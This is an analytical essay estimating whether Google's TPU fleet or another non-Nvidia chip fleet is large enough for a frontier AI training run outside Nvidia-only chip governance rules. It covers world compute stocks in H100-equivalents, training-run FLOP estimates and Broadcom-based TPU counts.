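# Whether a single non-Nvidia chip fleet is large enough for a frontier AI training run

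## Why could one uncovered fleet matter if most chips are covered?

AI accelerators are chips that specialize in matrix arithmetic, which makes up most of the computation in modern AI systems. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Others include Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium, AMD's Instinct series, and Ascend, from the Chinese company Huawei. Developers use these chips both to train models and to run them. In training, many thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers to fit a large body of data. Running the finished model for users is called inference. A company can split inference among many small groups of chips that work independently, but the chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results.

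Governance features are functions in a chip or its firmware that let an outside party, such as a government, verify or limit where the chip is or what it does. An export authority could use them to detect a smuggled chip, or a regulator could use them to check whether a very large training run was under way.

Some proposals for such features begin with Nvidia, because Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI computing power. A rule's *coverage* is the share of that power that comes from chips with the required feature. A rule for Nvidia alone could achieve fairly high coverage while involving only one company. But a developer needs only enough chips to train a large model, and Google or Amazon may have enough without any of Nvidia's.

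### Counting operations and chips

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. A frontier training run is about as large as the largest that any developer has carried out to date. As of September 2026, the largest with a public estimate was the run for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), so a developer can finish the same run quickly with many chips or slowly with fewer.

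Chips differ too much in speed to compare fleets by chip count alone, so counts are usually converted into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia GPU that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimated shipments, divides a chip's peak speed in low-precision 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's seventh-generation TPU equals about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 equals about two thirds of an H100e.

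These are theoretical peak speeds, which no real run sustains. The unit also leaves out memory, bandwidth and software stability, so an H100e of AMD chips may be worth more or less than an H100e of TPUs, depending on the job. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Using 8-bit speeds makes little difference when comparing chips, because peak speed generally doubles when the number of bits per value halves. It matters more when estimating how long a run takes, because a run in 16-bit arithmetic gets only about half the 8-bit speed.

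### Who made the world's stock

In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch AI put the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the figure to January 8, 2026. It rested on Nvidia revenue only through October 2025, and so missed most of a very large final quarter. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* breaks that quarter down by designer:

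| Designer | Shipments, Q4 2025 (H100e) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

The five add up to about 4.5 million H100e. Adding the earlier 15 million gives roughly 20 million H100e sold through 2025, with a little double counting for October. If Nvidia's 65% share holds for the whole stock, about 13 million of those are Nvidia's.

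Nvidia's own statements provide a rough check on the 13 million figure. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. A Blackwell GPU in its usual server has about 2.5 times the H100's peak speed, so these shipments equal about 11.5 million H100e. The last two months of the year would add about 2 million more, for a total of about 13.5 million. Epoch AI's model, which uses revenue and prices, has slightly more Hoppers and fewer Blackwells, and its total is a little under a million lower, so 13 million falls between the two estimates.

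Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* attributed over 60% of the total to Nvidia and most of the rest to Google and Amazon. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Google and lowered its estimate for Amazon. In January 2026 it increased its estimate of TPU computing power by 36%, after experts advised that they thought Google moved to new generations faster than its model assumed. In March it cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, after Amazon disclosed its own figure.

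Most of Epoch AI's estimates have 90% intervals that extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon. The database also counts chips when they are delivered, weeks or months before they are installed and running.

The 2025 totals are also old by now. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth at that rate from the 4.5 million H100e sold in late 2025 gives about 22 million more over the first three quarters of 2026, and a cumulative total near 42 million. Epoch AI's topic page *AI chips* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Applying that growth to the autumn 2025 total of 15 million gives 39 million. About 40 million H100e is therefore a reasonable figure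 for the end of September 2026, though it is an extrapolation.

The estimate could be somewhat high. Epoch AI sees weak signs of slower growth, perhaps a lull between chip generations, and Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin generation through July. The lull seems to have ended the following quarter, when Nvidia's revenue reached $115.8 billion, with $20 billion from Vera Rubin (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

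Nvidia's share has probably not changed much since the end of 2025. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100e and double the computing power shipped the quarter before. That is 22% of projected world sales of about 9 million H100e, almost exactly Google's share at the end of 2025. If Nvidia has also kept its 65% share, about 26 million of the 40 million H100e are its chips.

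A rule that applies only to Nvidia can therefore reach at most 65% coverage. Older chips count toward that figure only if a firmware update can add the feature. The chips sold in the first nine months of 2026 roughly equal all those sold before, so a rule that reached only new Nvidia chips from January 2026 onward would have had coverage of about a third by September.

### The objection

Suppose that coverage were much better than that, say 90%. For many purposes this would be excellent. If the worry were the total amount of AI labor that uncontrolled chips could supply, then covering 90% of the chips would remove about 90% of the worry. Training does not work like this, as the following argument brings out:

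1. A frontier training run needs an absolute amount of compute, not a share of the world's compute.
2. At least one uncovered fleet exceeds that amount.
3. The chips in that fleet can work together on one run, and their operator can free them from other work.
4. Therefore, high coverage does not by itself limit training.

The first premise is hard to deny, because the number of chips a training run needs doesn't depend on how many chips other people own. Better algorithms lower that number, more ambitious goals raise it, and a developer willing to train for longer can use fewer chips. The other two premises are empirical. We can check whether some fleet is large enough by counting chips. Whether its chips can be joined for one run is an engineering question, and whether they can be freed from other work depends largely on what the operator would give up.

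The arithmetic behind the argument is short. Let W be the world's stock of AI computing power in H100e, R the number of H100e that a run needs, and c the coverage. The uncovered remainder is (1 − c) × W. It is too small for the run only if

(1 − c) × W < R, which is the same as c > 1 − R/W.

Suppose W is 20 million H100e, the stock at the end of 2025, and R is 0.4 million, a round number somewhat above what the Grok 4 run would take in three months on ordinary assumptions. At 90% coverage, 2 million H100e remain uncovered, five times R. Coverage would have to exceed 1 − 0.4/20, or 98%, before the remainder was too small for the run. At Nvidia's 65%, 7 million H100e remain uncovered, more than seventeen times R.

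The threshold stays high even allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. If the true stock were a third smaller than 20 million, the threshold would be 97%, and if it were half as large again, about 98.7%. Doubling R lowers the threshold only to 96%. For 65% coverage to constrain a single run, that run would have to need 7 million H100e, over a third of everything sold through 2025.

Growth in the stock has the opposite effect. If W grows to 40 million and R is unchanged, the threshold rises to 99%. But R also changes, so the threshold over time depends on the ratio of R to W.

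The formula makes the objection look too strong in one respect, because it treats the uncovered chips as if they had one owner. A remainder of 2 million H100e is no use for a run that needs 0.4 million if a hundred owners hold 20,000 each. Even six equal owners would have only about 333,000 each, so any of them would need a partner. Coverage above 1 − R/W guarantees that the remainder is too small for the run. Below that level, whether the run is possible depends on how concentrated the remainder is.

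The uncovered chips are likely to be concentrated in a few companies' hands. A rule that covers chips by designer leaves out whole product lines, and the largest of these belong mostly to the companies that designed them. In its estimates of chip ownership through 2025, Epoch AI (2026) assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium to Amazon. Ownership of AI compute as a whole is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

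### Vendor fleet, operator fleet, site

"Google's fleet" can mean several things, and the objection is easier or harder to sustain depending on which one its proponent has in mind.

A *vendor fleet* is all the working chips of one designer, whoever owns them. This is the natural unit for a rule, because a regulator would require a governance feature in a designer's chips. But it is a poor guide to who could carry out a large training run, because the chips may be split among many owners. No one controls all of Nvidia's chips, which are spread among large cloud companies, smaller ones such as CoreWeave, AI developers, and projects backed by foreign governments. AMD's far smaller fleet is also divided, since Meta and Microsoft bought most of it.

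An *operator fleet* is all the chips of one design that a single company can direct. The argument above usually depends on the size of this fleet, which is harder to determine. Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025 because of its TPUs. But Epoch AI warns against treating this total as the compute available to Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models. DeepMind shares it with other Google products and outside cloud customers.

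The fleet of all TPUs has also begun to diverge from the fleet that Google operates. In September 2026, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that shipments of the latest TPU for the AI developer Anthropic were growing alongside those for Google, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's ownership figures count rented chips as the cloud company's, but a developer with a long lease on a large cluster may decide what runs on it from day to day. The operator fleet that matters for training can therefore be smaller than the fleet a company owns, or much larger.

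A *site* is one data center campus. Chips on the same campus are the easiest to connect, so the objection would face fewer engineering difficulties if a single site were big enough. Sites are much smaller than fleets, but they are growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100e. By September 2026, the largest known site was the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic, at roughly 700,000 H100e. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it. New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, so a rule for Nvidia chips alone would not cover it, and on paper it has 1.75 times the 0.4 million H100e in the example.

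## How much compute does a frontier run take, and how many chips is that?

The 0.4 million H100e in the coverage example was only a round number. For a better estimate, we need the total FLOP of the largest real runs, which simple arithmetic can convert into the number of chips running for a given time. The total is harder to find because the companies that do these runs rarely publish it.

### How outsiders estimate the size of a run

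When a developer publishes a model's design, anyone can count the operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the usual rule for language models, which is about six FLOP for each parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) on each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Two of the six are used to make the model's prediction, and the other four to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with one trillion parameters that learns from 80 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × 8 × 10^13 = 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count toward the total.

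If the design is secret, the best evidence is usually the hardware:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization.

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes to useful arithmetic during the run. Chips lose the rest mostly while waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips. Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large runs at 30% to 50%. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% utilization it performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days.

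For some models, even the training hardware is unknown. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating scores to training compute among models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

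### Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that the training took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, based on the training time, the available hardware, and statements from xAI and its founder, Elon Musk.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in the same month, and its training compute is much less certain. The same Epoch AI list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, an estimate based on benchmark scores. But in its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated the hardware directly, because it had better evidence for that, and arrived at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, the low ends of those ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the high ends give 5.6 × 10^26. Even the low figure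 is about twice the benchmark estimate, and utilization would have to fall to about 21% for the two to match.

The hardware estimate is probably more accurate. Benchmark scores measure how good a model is, so a model that disappoints for its size will look smaller than it was. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts how GPT-4.5 disappointed.

Grok 4 followed in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a figure scaled up from what it knew about Grok 3 and based on xAI statements it describes as often vague. In the same work, Epoch AI puts the chip time at 246 million H100-hours and the cost at about $490 million.

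These two figures for Grok 4 do not quite match. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 246 million H100-hours produce only 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 5 × 10^26 would take 57% utilization, which is above the typical range, unless xAI did some of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic. So either the FLOP figure is somewhat high or the chip time is somewhat low. The discrepancy is modest for this field, where even Epoch AI's highest confidence label allows an error of a factor of three in either direction, which for Grok 4 would mean 1.7 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

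### Reinforcement learning, and why GPT-5 was smaller

Developers train language models in two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In post-training, developers refine the model, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Post-training used to add a negligible amount of FLOP. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

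New reinforcement learning methods then made extra post-training far more valuable. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to get the same overall performance with only $20 million of pretraining and no increase in post-training spending.

OpenAI could therefore build GPT-5 on a smaller model than GPT-4.5 and still get better results on useful tasks such as coding. In principle, it could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, more problems to train on and more time, and Anthropic's models were already ahead of OpenAI's in coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

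Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary because developers had been scaling up post-training so quickly that it would soon use about as much compute as pretraining. After that, further growth in post-training would noticeably increase total training compute.

Grok 4 was an early sign of this. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that xAI said the model used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3 did. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025) reports that this equaled the compute used for pretraining.

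"Equal" could mean equal in FLOP or equal in chip time. If Grok 4's pretraining was about as large as Grok 3's, and xAI matched it in FLOP with reinforcement learning, the total would be around 9 × 10^26 FLOP rather than 5 × 10^26. If xAI matched it in chip time, the total would be much lower, because chips perform fewer FLOP per hour in reinforcement learning. They spend much of that hour generating answers one token at a time, and most of the generation time goes to fetching the model's parameters from memory.

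Developers can also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the smaller model's compute total should then include the large model's training. The totals below count only the model's own pretraining and post-training.

### What is known about the runs of 2026

The methods above work poorly for the newest models. Developers release few details, and benchmark scores have become a poor guide to training compute because a reasoning model can score higher by working longer on each answer. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models had no compute figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and included them only because their performance and their developers' resources made a large training run likely.

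GPT-6 Astra, which began rolling out in September 2026, was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to the company's president, Greg Brockman, in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. The GPUs were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. A month later the New York Times published compute estimates for each generation of GPT, which Parekh (2026) relays in *AI*. They rise from 18 quintillion calculations for GPT-1 to nearly an octillion (10^27) for GPT-6 Astra. The increase is given as fifty million times, which implies about 9 × 10^26 calculations for GPT-6 Astra.

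The two reports agree. At 2.5 H100e each, 100,000 Blackwell GPUs equal 250,000 H100e. At 40% utilization, they would perform 9 × 10^26 FLOP in about 105 days in 16-bit arithmetic, or in half that time in 8-bit. However, the newspaper may have started from the same GPU count, so the agreement may not be independent confirmation. If the FLOP figure is about right, GPT-6 Astra overtook Grok 4 as the largest run with a public estimate, and Epoch AI was correct that GPT-6 would be larger than GPT-4.5.

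Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, gives a higher estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for pretraining a 2026 frontier model. Nesov assumed that the leading AI companies each had one to two gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the largest run used about 300 megawatts of it, enough to power about 200,000 H100s. Running those chips for three months at 40% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic gives that total.

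This estimate is one analyst's inference about what a company with that much hardware would probably do, and no part of it is based on a disclosure about any particular model. The assumption of 8-bit arithmetic by itself doubles the estimate.

In early December 2026, a disclosure from Anthropic suggested that the estimate was too high, at least for that company. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and often considerably less. An Anthropic researcher confirmed that this included reinforcement learning. Nesov replied that "most" allows for exceptions, and thought Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were probably among them. But Nesov also lowered the earlier guesses, and now uses a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0, less than a quarter of 1.3 × 10^27.

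Many leading 2026 models take about 10^26 FLOP or less to train, but the largest may take close to 10^27. That puts a frontier run between 5 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, and Nesov's original figure is a cautious upper value.

### The final run is a small part of development

All these totals are for the final run, which produces the released model. Before that run, a developer runs experiments at many scales, generates training data, and trains models it never releases.

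*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final training runs with R&D compute spending at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. It takes OpenAI's spending from press reports, and that of MiniMax and Z.ai from the documents they filed before listing on the stock exchange. It then estimates the cost of the final runs for each company's released models.

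| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. Without them, the share drops to about 12%. The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final run probably accounts for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

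A fleet large enough for one training run may be too small for the developer's whole R&D program. On the assumptions below, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy 163,000 H100e for 90 days, equivalent to about 40,000 H100e running for a year. If that run is 9.6% of the developer's R&D compute, the whole program needs about 420,000 H100e all year round. If the share is 22.6%, as at MiniMax, the program needs about 180,000.

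But the rest of the program is mostly smaller jobs, which don't have to run on the same fleet as the final run. A developer could experiment on Nvidia chips, even ones with governance features, and move only the final run to an uncovered fleet. A developer that already knows what works can skip many of the experiments. The final run therefore sets the minimum size for a single fleet, while the compute used by the whole program is a better guide to who is likely to reach the frontier unaided.

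### From FLOP to chips

To get a number of chips, we turn the hardware formula around:

chips = total FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × seconds).

With the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, 40% utilization and 90 days, the denominator is

9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 = 3.08 × 10^21 FLOP per H100.

This is the *90-day yardstick*. It gives about 163,000 H100e for 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and about 423,000 for 1.3 × 10^27. The 0.4 million H100e in the coverage example would perform 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, which is close to Nesov's figure and well above Grok 4's.

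We can check the yardstick against a separate calculation. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, also used 16-bit speeds to calculate how many GPT-4-scale runs the largest site could complete side by side in a month. At Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, twenty runs take 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 410,000 H100e by the yardstick. That is close to the 390,000 or so implied for the date of Lee's analysis by the growth rate given earlier for the largest site, which doubles every seven months from 80,000 H100e in August 2024.

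Each input can change the answer, but duration can change it most. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, and Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 at 90 to 165 days. In a sample of 38 frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time had grown by about 1.4 times a year. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months, because chips and algorithms keep improving and a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with better ones. If the trend continues, runs will reach that limit in about May 2027, which would put a typical frontier run in mid-2026 at around six months. The yardstick's 90 days is therefore on the short side, and a developer willing to train for longer would need fewer chips than it implies.

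Utilization matters less, because it is rarely far outside 30% to 50% in large runs. The table shows both effects for a run of Grok 4's size.

| Utilization | 90 days | 180 days | 270 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 217,000 H100e | 108,000 | 72,000 |
| 40% | 163,000 H100e | 81,000 | 54,000 |
| 50% | 130,000 H100e | 65,000 | 43,000 |

The number of chips needed for a run of 10^27 FLOP depends on such choices. Josh You told Transformer that it would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and likely more. The yardstick gives 325,000 H100e, but 200,000 H100s would be enough if the developer ran them for 146 days.

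The third input is number format. At the same utilization, an 8-bit run needs half as many chips as a 16-bit one. That would be 81,000 chips for Grok 4's total and 211,000 for 1.3 × 10^27. The saving may be smaller in practice, because faster arithmetic doesn't speed up memory or the links between chips, so the chips may spend more of their time waiting. Low-precision arithmetic also introduces rounding errors, which developers have to keep from ruining the run. For the one model in their sample that used 8-bit training, Denain and Wu assumed a peak speed only about 1.5 times the 16-bit figure.

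Reinforcement learning, by contrast, raises the number of chips needed because its utilization is lower. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Suppose a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP does nine tenths of its arithmetic in pretraining at 40% utilization and one tenth in reinforcement learning at 5%. Reinforcement learning then takes nearly as much chip time as pretraining, and finishing in 90 days requires 276,000 H100e, compared with 163,000 if the whole run were at 40%. With reinforcement learning at 10%, the run would need about 211,000. A developer could therefore truthfully say it spent equally on the two phases even though it did nearly all the arithmetic in pretraining.

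The extra chips are easier to find than one would expect from their number, because generating answers is inference, and a developer can run much of it on separate groups of machines. Pretraining needs the most chips working closely together.

### Where H100-equivalents mislead

The yardstick treats every H100e as equal, although the unit leaves out memory, links between chips and software. For example, the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, counts as one H100e because it has the same peak speed as the H100. But it has worse memory and slower links to other chips, so Denain and Wu assumed pretraining utilization of only 15% to 35%. At 25% utilization, a developer would need 1.6 H800s to match one H100 at 40%.

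Memory capacity and speed both affect a run. A chip with little memory can hold only a small piece of the model, so the developer has to spread the model over more chips, which then have to exchange more data. A chip with slow memory leaves its arithmetic units idle while they wait for data. Slow memory is most limiting when the model is generating text, so it matters more for reinforcement learning and inference than for pretraining.

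For this reason, Epoch AI has begun to measure inference capacity separately, using an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Both calculations covered the same chips, so a count in H100e missed much of the improvement in what they could do for users, although this is little evidence of how they compare in pretraining.

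Software also affects how many chips a run needs, and a chip's peak speed doesn't reflect this. To train one model efficiently, thousands of chips need programs that divide up the calculation, time the exchanges between chips, and recover when one fails. Nvidia's customers have had many years to improve theirs. A developer new to another kind of chip might get lower utilization at first, or lose days to crashes, and would need more chips or more time to make up for it.

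The yardstick also assumes that a chip's 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed, which is true of the H100 and most chips so far. But according to Nesov's reply to backslashN, Nvidia's new Rubin chips do 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit. One H100e of Rubin chips would therefore be worth less than half an H100 in a 16-bit run. The yardstick would similarly overrate any other chip designed mainly for low-precision arithmetic.

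We can allow for most of these differences by changing the utilization in the formula rather than the unit. If a fleet seems poorly suited to training, 25% is a pessimistic but reasonable value, and it raises every threshold by 60%. The table gives that case alongside the yardstick. The main threshold for a frontier run is 163,000 H100e, and the cautious one is 423,000.

| Run | Total FLOP | 90-day yardstick (H100e) | In 8-bit, or over 180 days | At 25% utilization |
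|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 1 × 10^26 | 33,000 | 16,000 | 52,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 163,000 | 81,000 | 260,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 × 10^26 | 293,000 | 146,000 | 468,000 |
| Nesov's original figure for 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 423,000 | 211,000 | 676,000 |

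## How large is Google's TPU fleet?

Google does not publish how many TPUs it has. The best public estimates are Epoch AI's, which start from Broadcom's accounts. Google designs the overall architecture of a TPU, and Broadcom does the detailed physical design, orders the chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and sells them to Google. Google's spending on TPUs is therefore part of Broadcom's revenue. Dividing that spending by the price of a chip gives the number of chips Google bought, if both figures can be determined.

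### From Broadcom's revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the calculation. It is easiest to follow for Broadcom's fiscal year 2024, which ended around the start of November, because Broadcom's other large customer disclosed what it paid.

Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors that year, some of it from networking products. Its executives have said that custom AI chips, each made to one customer's design, bring in roughly 65% to 70% of the total, or about $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Google and Meta were the two main buyers of these chips. Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

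The next step is the price of a chip, which neither company publishes. Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs to produce by adding up the processor itself, its memory, the advanced packaging that joins the two, and the remaining parts and testing. It then allows for Broadcom's gross margin, which is the share of the price left after production costs. Epoch AI's central figure is 60%, with a plausible range of 50% to 65%. The price is

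production cost / (1 − margin),

so a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to produce sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin.

The last step is to divide the spending among the generations of TPU, because they differ greatly in price and speed. Little public information is available about this, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts. It believes that Google switches production quickly from one generation to the next, while Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters. But Google makes two kinds of TPU at the same time. The cheaper ones are optimized for inference, and the larger ones, which have more memory, are meant for training.

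In calendar 2024 Google was buying three versions. The table adds up Epoch AI's median estimates for the four quarters.

| TPU | Price | Chips | Spending | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $2,700 | 1,451,000 | $3.9 billion | 0.20 | 288,000 |
| v5p | $6,000 | 522,000 | $3.1 billion | 0.46 | 242,000 |
| v6e | $4,100 | 214,000 | $0.9 billion | 0.93 | 198,000 |
| All | | 2,187,000 | $7.9 billion | | 728,000 |

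The spending comes to slightly more than $7.5 billion because the calendar year ends two months after Broadcom's, and sales were growing.

Multiplying Broadcom's fiscal 2025 AI revenue of $20 billion by a custom-chip share of 65% gives $13 billion in custom-chip revenue. Google's share of that is less certain because Meta's figure is missing. Epoch AI estimates Google's share at about $12 billion, or roughly 90%. It gets a similar result by assuming that Google's spending with Broadcom grew as fast as Google's total capital spending. Other analysts' estimates range from $11 billion to $13 billion.

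We can apply the same steps to a recent quarter. In the three months to August 2, 2026, Broadcom had $16.7 billion of AI revenue, 73% of it from custom chips, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026). That is $12.2 billion of custom-chip revenue. HSBC forecast that Google would account for 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026, which leaves $9.5 billion for TPUs. The main TPU in production was the seventh generation, called Ironwood or v7, at an estimated $12,000 each. At that price, Google would have bought about 790,000 chips, close to Josh You's estimate of 800,000 for the third quarter.

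The close match is partly luck. Analysts' estimates of Ironwood's price range from $8,000 to $13,000, and at $8,000 the same money would buy 1.2 million chips. HSBC's 78% may also include TPUs that Broadcom delivers to companies other than Google. But the published estimate does follow from Broadcom's accounts without unusual assumptions.

### How much the estimate depends on the mix

The assumed mix of TPU generations is the weakest part of the method. In 2024, v6e accounted for 11% of the spending and 27% of the computing power. Google paid about $13,600 per H100e for v5e chips and about $4,400 for v6e, so each dollar of assumed spending that Epoch AI moves from v5e to v6e buys about three times as much compute.

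Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that the January 2026 revision raised the fleet's estimated computing power by 36%, but the estimated number of chips by only 5% and their total cost by 3%. Most of the change came from the timing of Google's switch from v5e to v6e. In the new version, Google stops buying v5e by the end of 2024, and v6e is dominant by the first quarter of 2025.

The doubling of shipments in the third quarter of 2026, measured in H100e, also depends on the mix of chips. Broadcom's AI revenue rose 55% from the previous quarter's $10.8 billion, a figure given in Telecompaper's *Broadcom Q2 semiconductor revenue from AI climbs 143%*. You estimates that the number of TPUs rose by only about 65%, which implies that the average TPU went from about 2.1 H100e to 2.5 H100e in one quarter. This is plausible if Ironwood was replacing older chips, but it is an inference, so it is less certain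 than the revenue growth.

### The total so far

Google's TPU fleet totaled about 3.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's ownership data, with a 90% interval of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Epoch's shipment data give a similar total. The medians in its quarterly table add up to about 3.1 million H100e through November 2, 2025, and two more months at the late-2025 rate of 976,000 a quarter would bring the total to about 3.75 million. The same table's total for the end of 2024 is 0.94 million, so the fleet roughly quadrupled in a year.

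The interval is probably too narrow. Epoch AI produces its intervals by repeating the calculation many times with uncertain inputs drawn at random from their ranges, which doesn't account for mistakes in the ranges themselves. If the January revision affected the whole stock equally, the earlier assumptions would have given about 2.7 million H100e for the end of 2025, well below the bottom of the current interval.

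We can add to the 2025 stock 1 million H100e for the second quarter of 2026 and 2 million for the third. We also assume 1 million for the first quarter, because the quarters before and after it were both close to that. The total at the end of September is therefore about 7.7 million H100e, or 19% of the estimated world stock of 40 million. It could be as low as 5.8 million or as high as 10.5 million if the 2026 shipments are off by a factor of 1.5 and the 2025 stock is at the corresponding end of its interval.

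At the third quarter's rate, shipments in October and November would add 1.3 million H100e, bringing the total to about 9 million by early December. This may be an underestimate, because Broadcom expected its AI revenue to rise by a further 30% in the quarter after August 2.

There are several reasons why the true figures might differ:

- You published the third-quarter estimate in early November, when Broadcom had reported results only through August 2. If the estimate describes Broadcom's fiscal quarter, the total for the end of September would be more than 8 million.
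- Epoch AI does not subtract chips that Google has retired. This matters little, because all the TPUs in its data from before 2024 add up to only about 0.2 million H100e.
- The totals count deliveries, and Broadcom's Hock Tan told analysts that customers may not be able to deploy chips as quickly as Broadcom ships them.
- A method based on Broadcom's revenue misses any TPU that Google buys through another company. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* reports that the Taiwanese company MediaTek designed one of the two eighth-generation TPUs.

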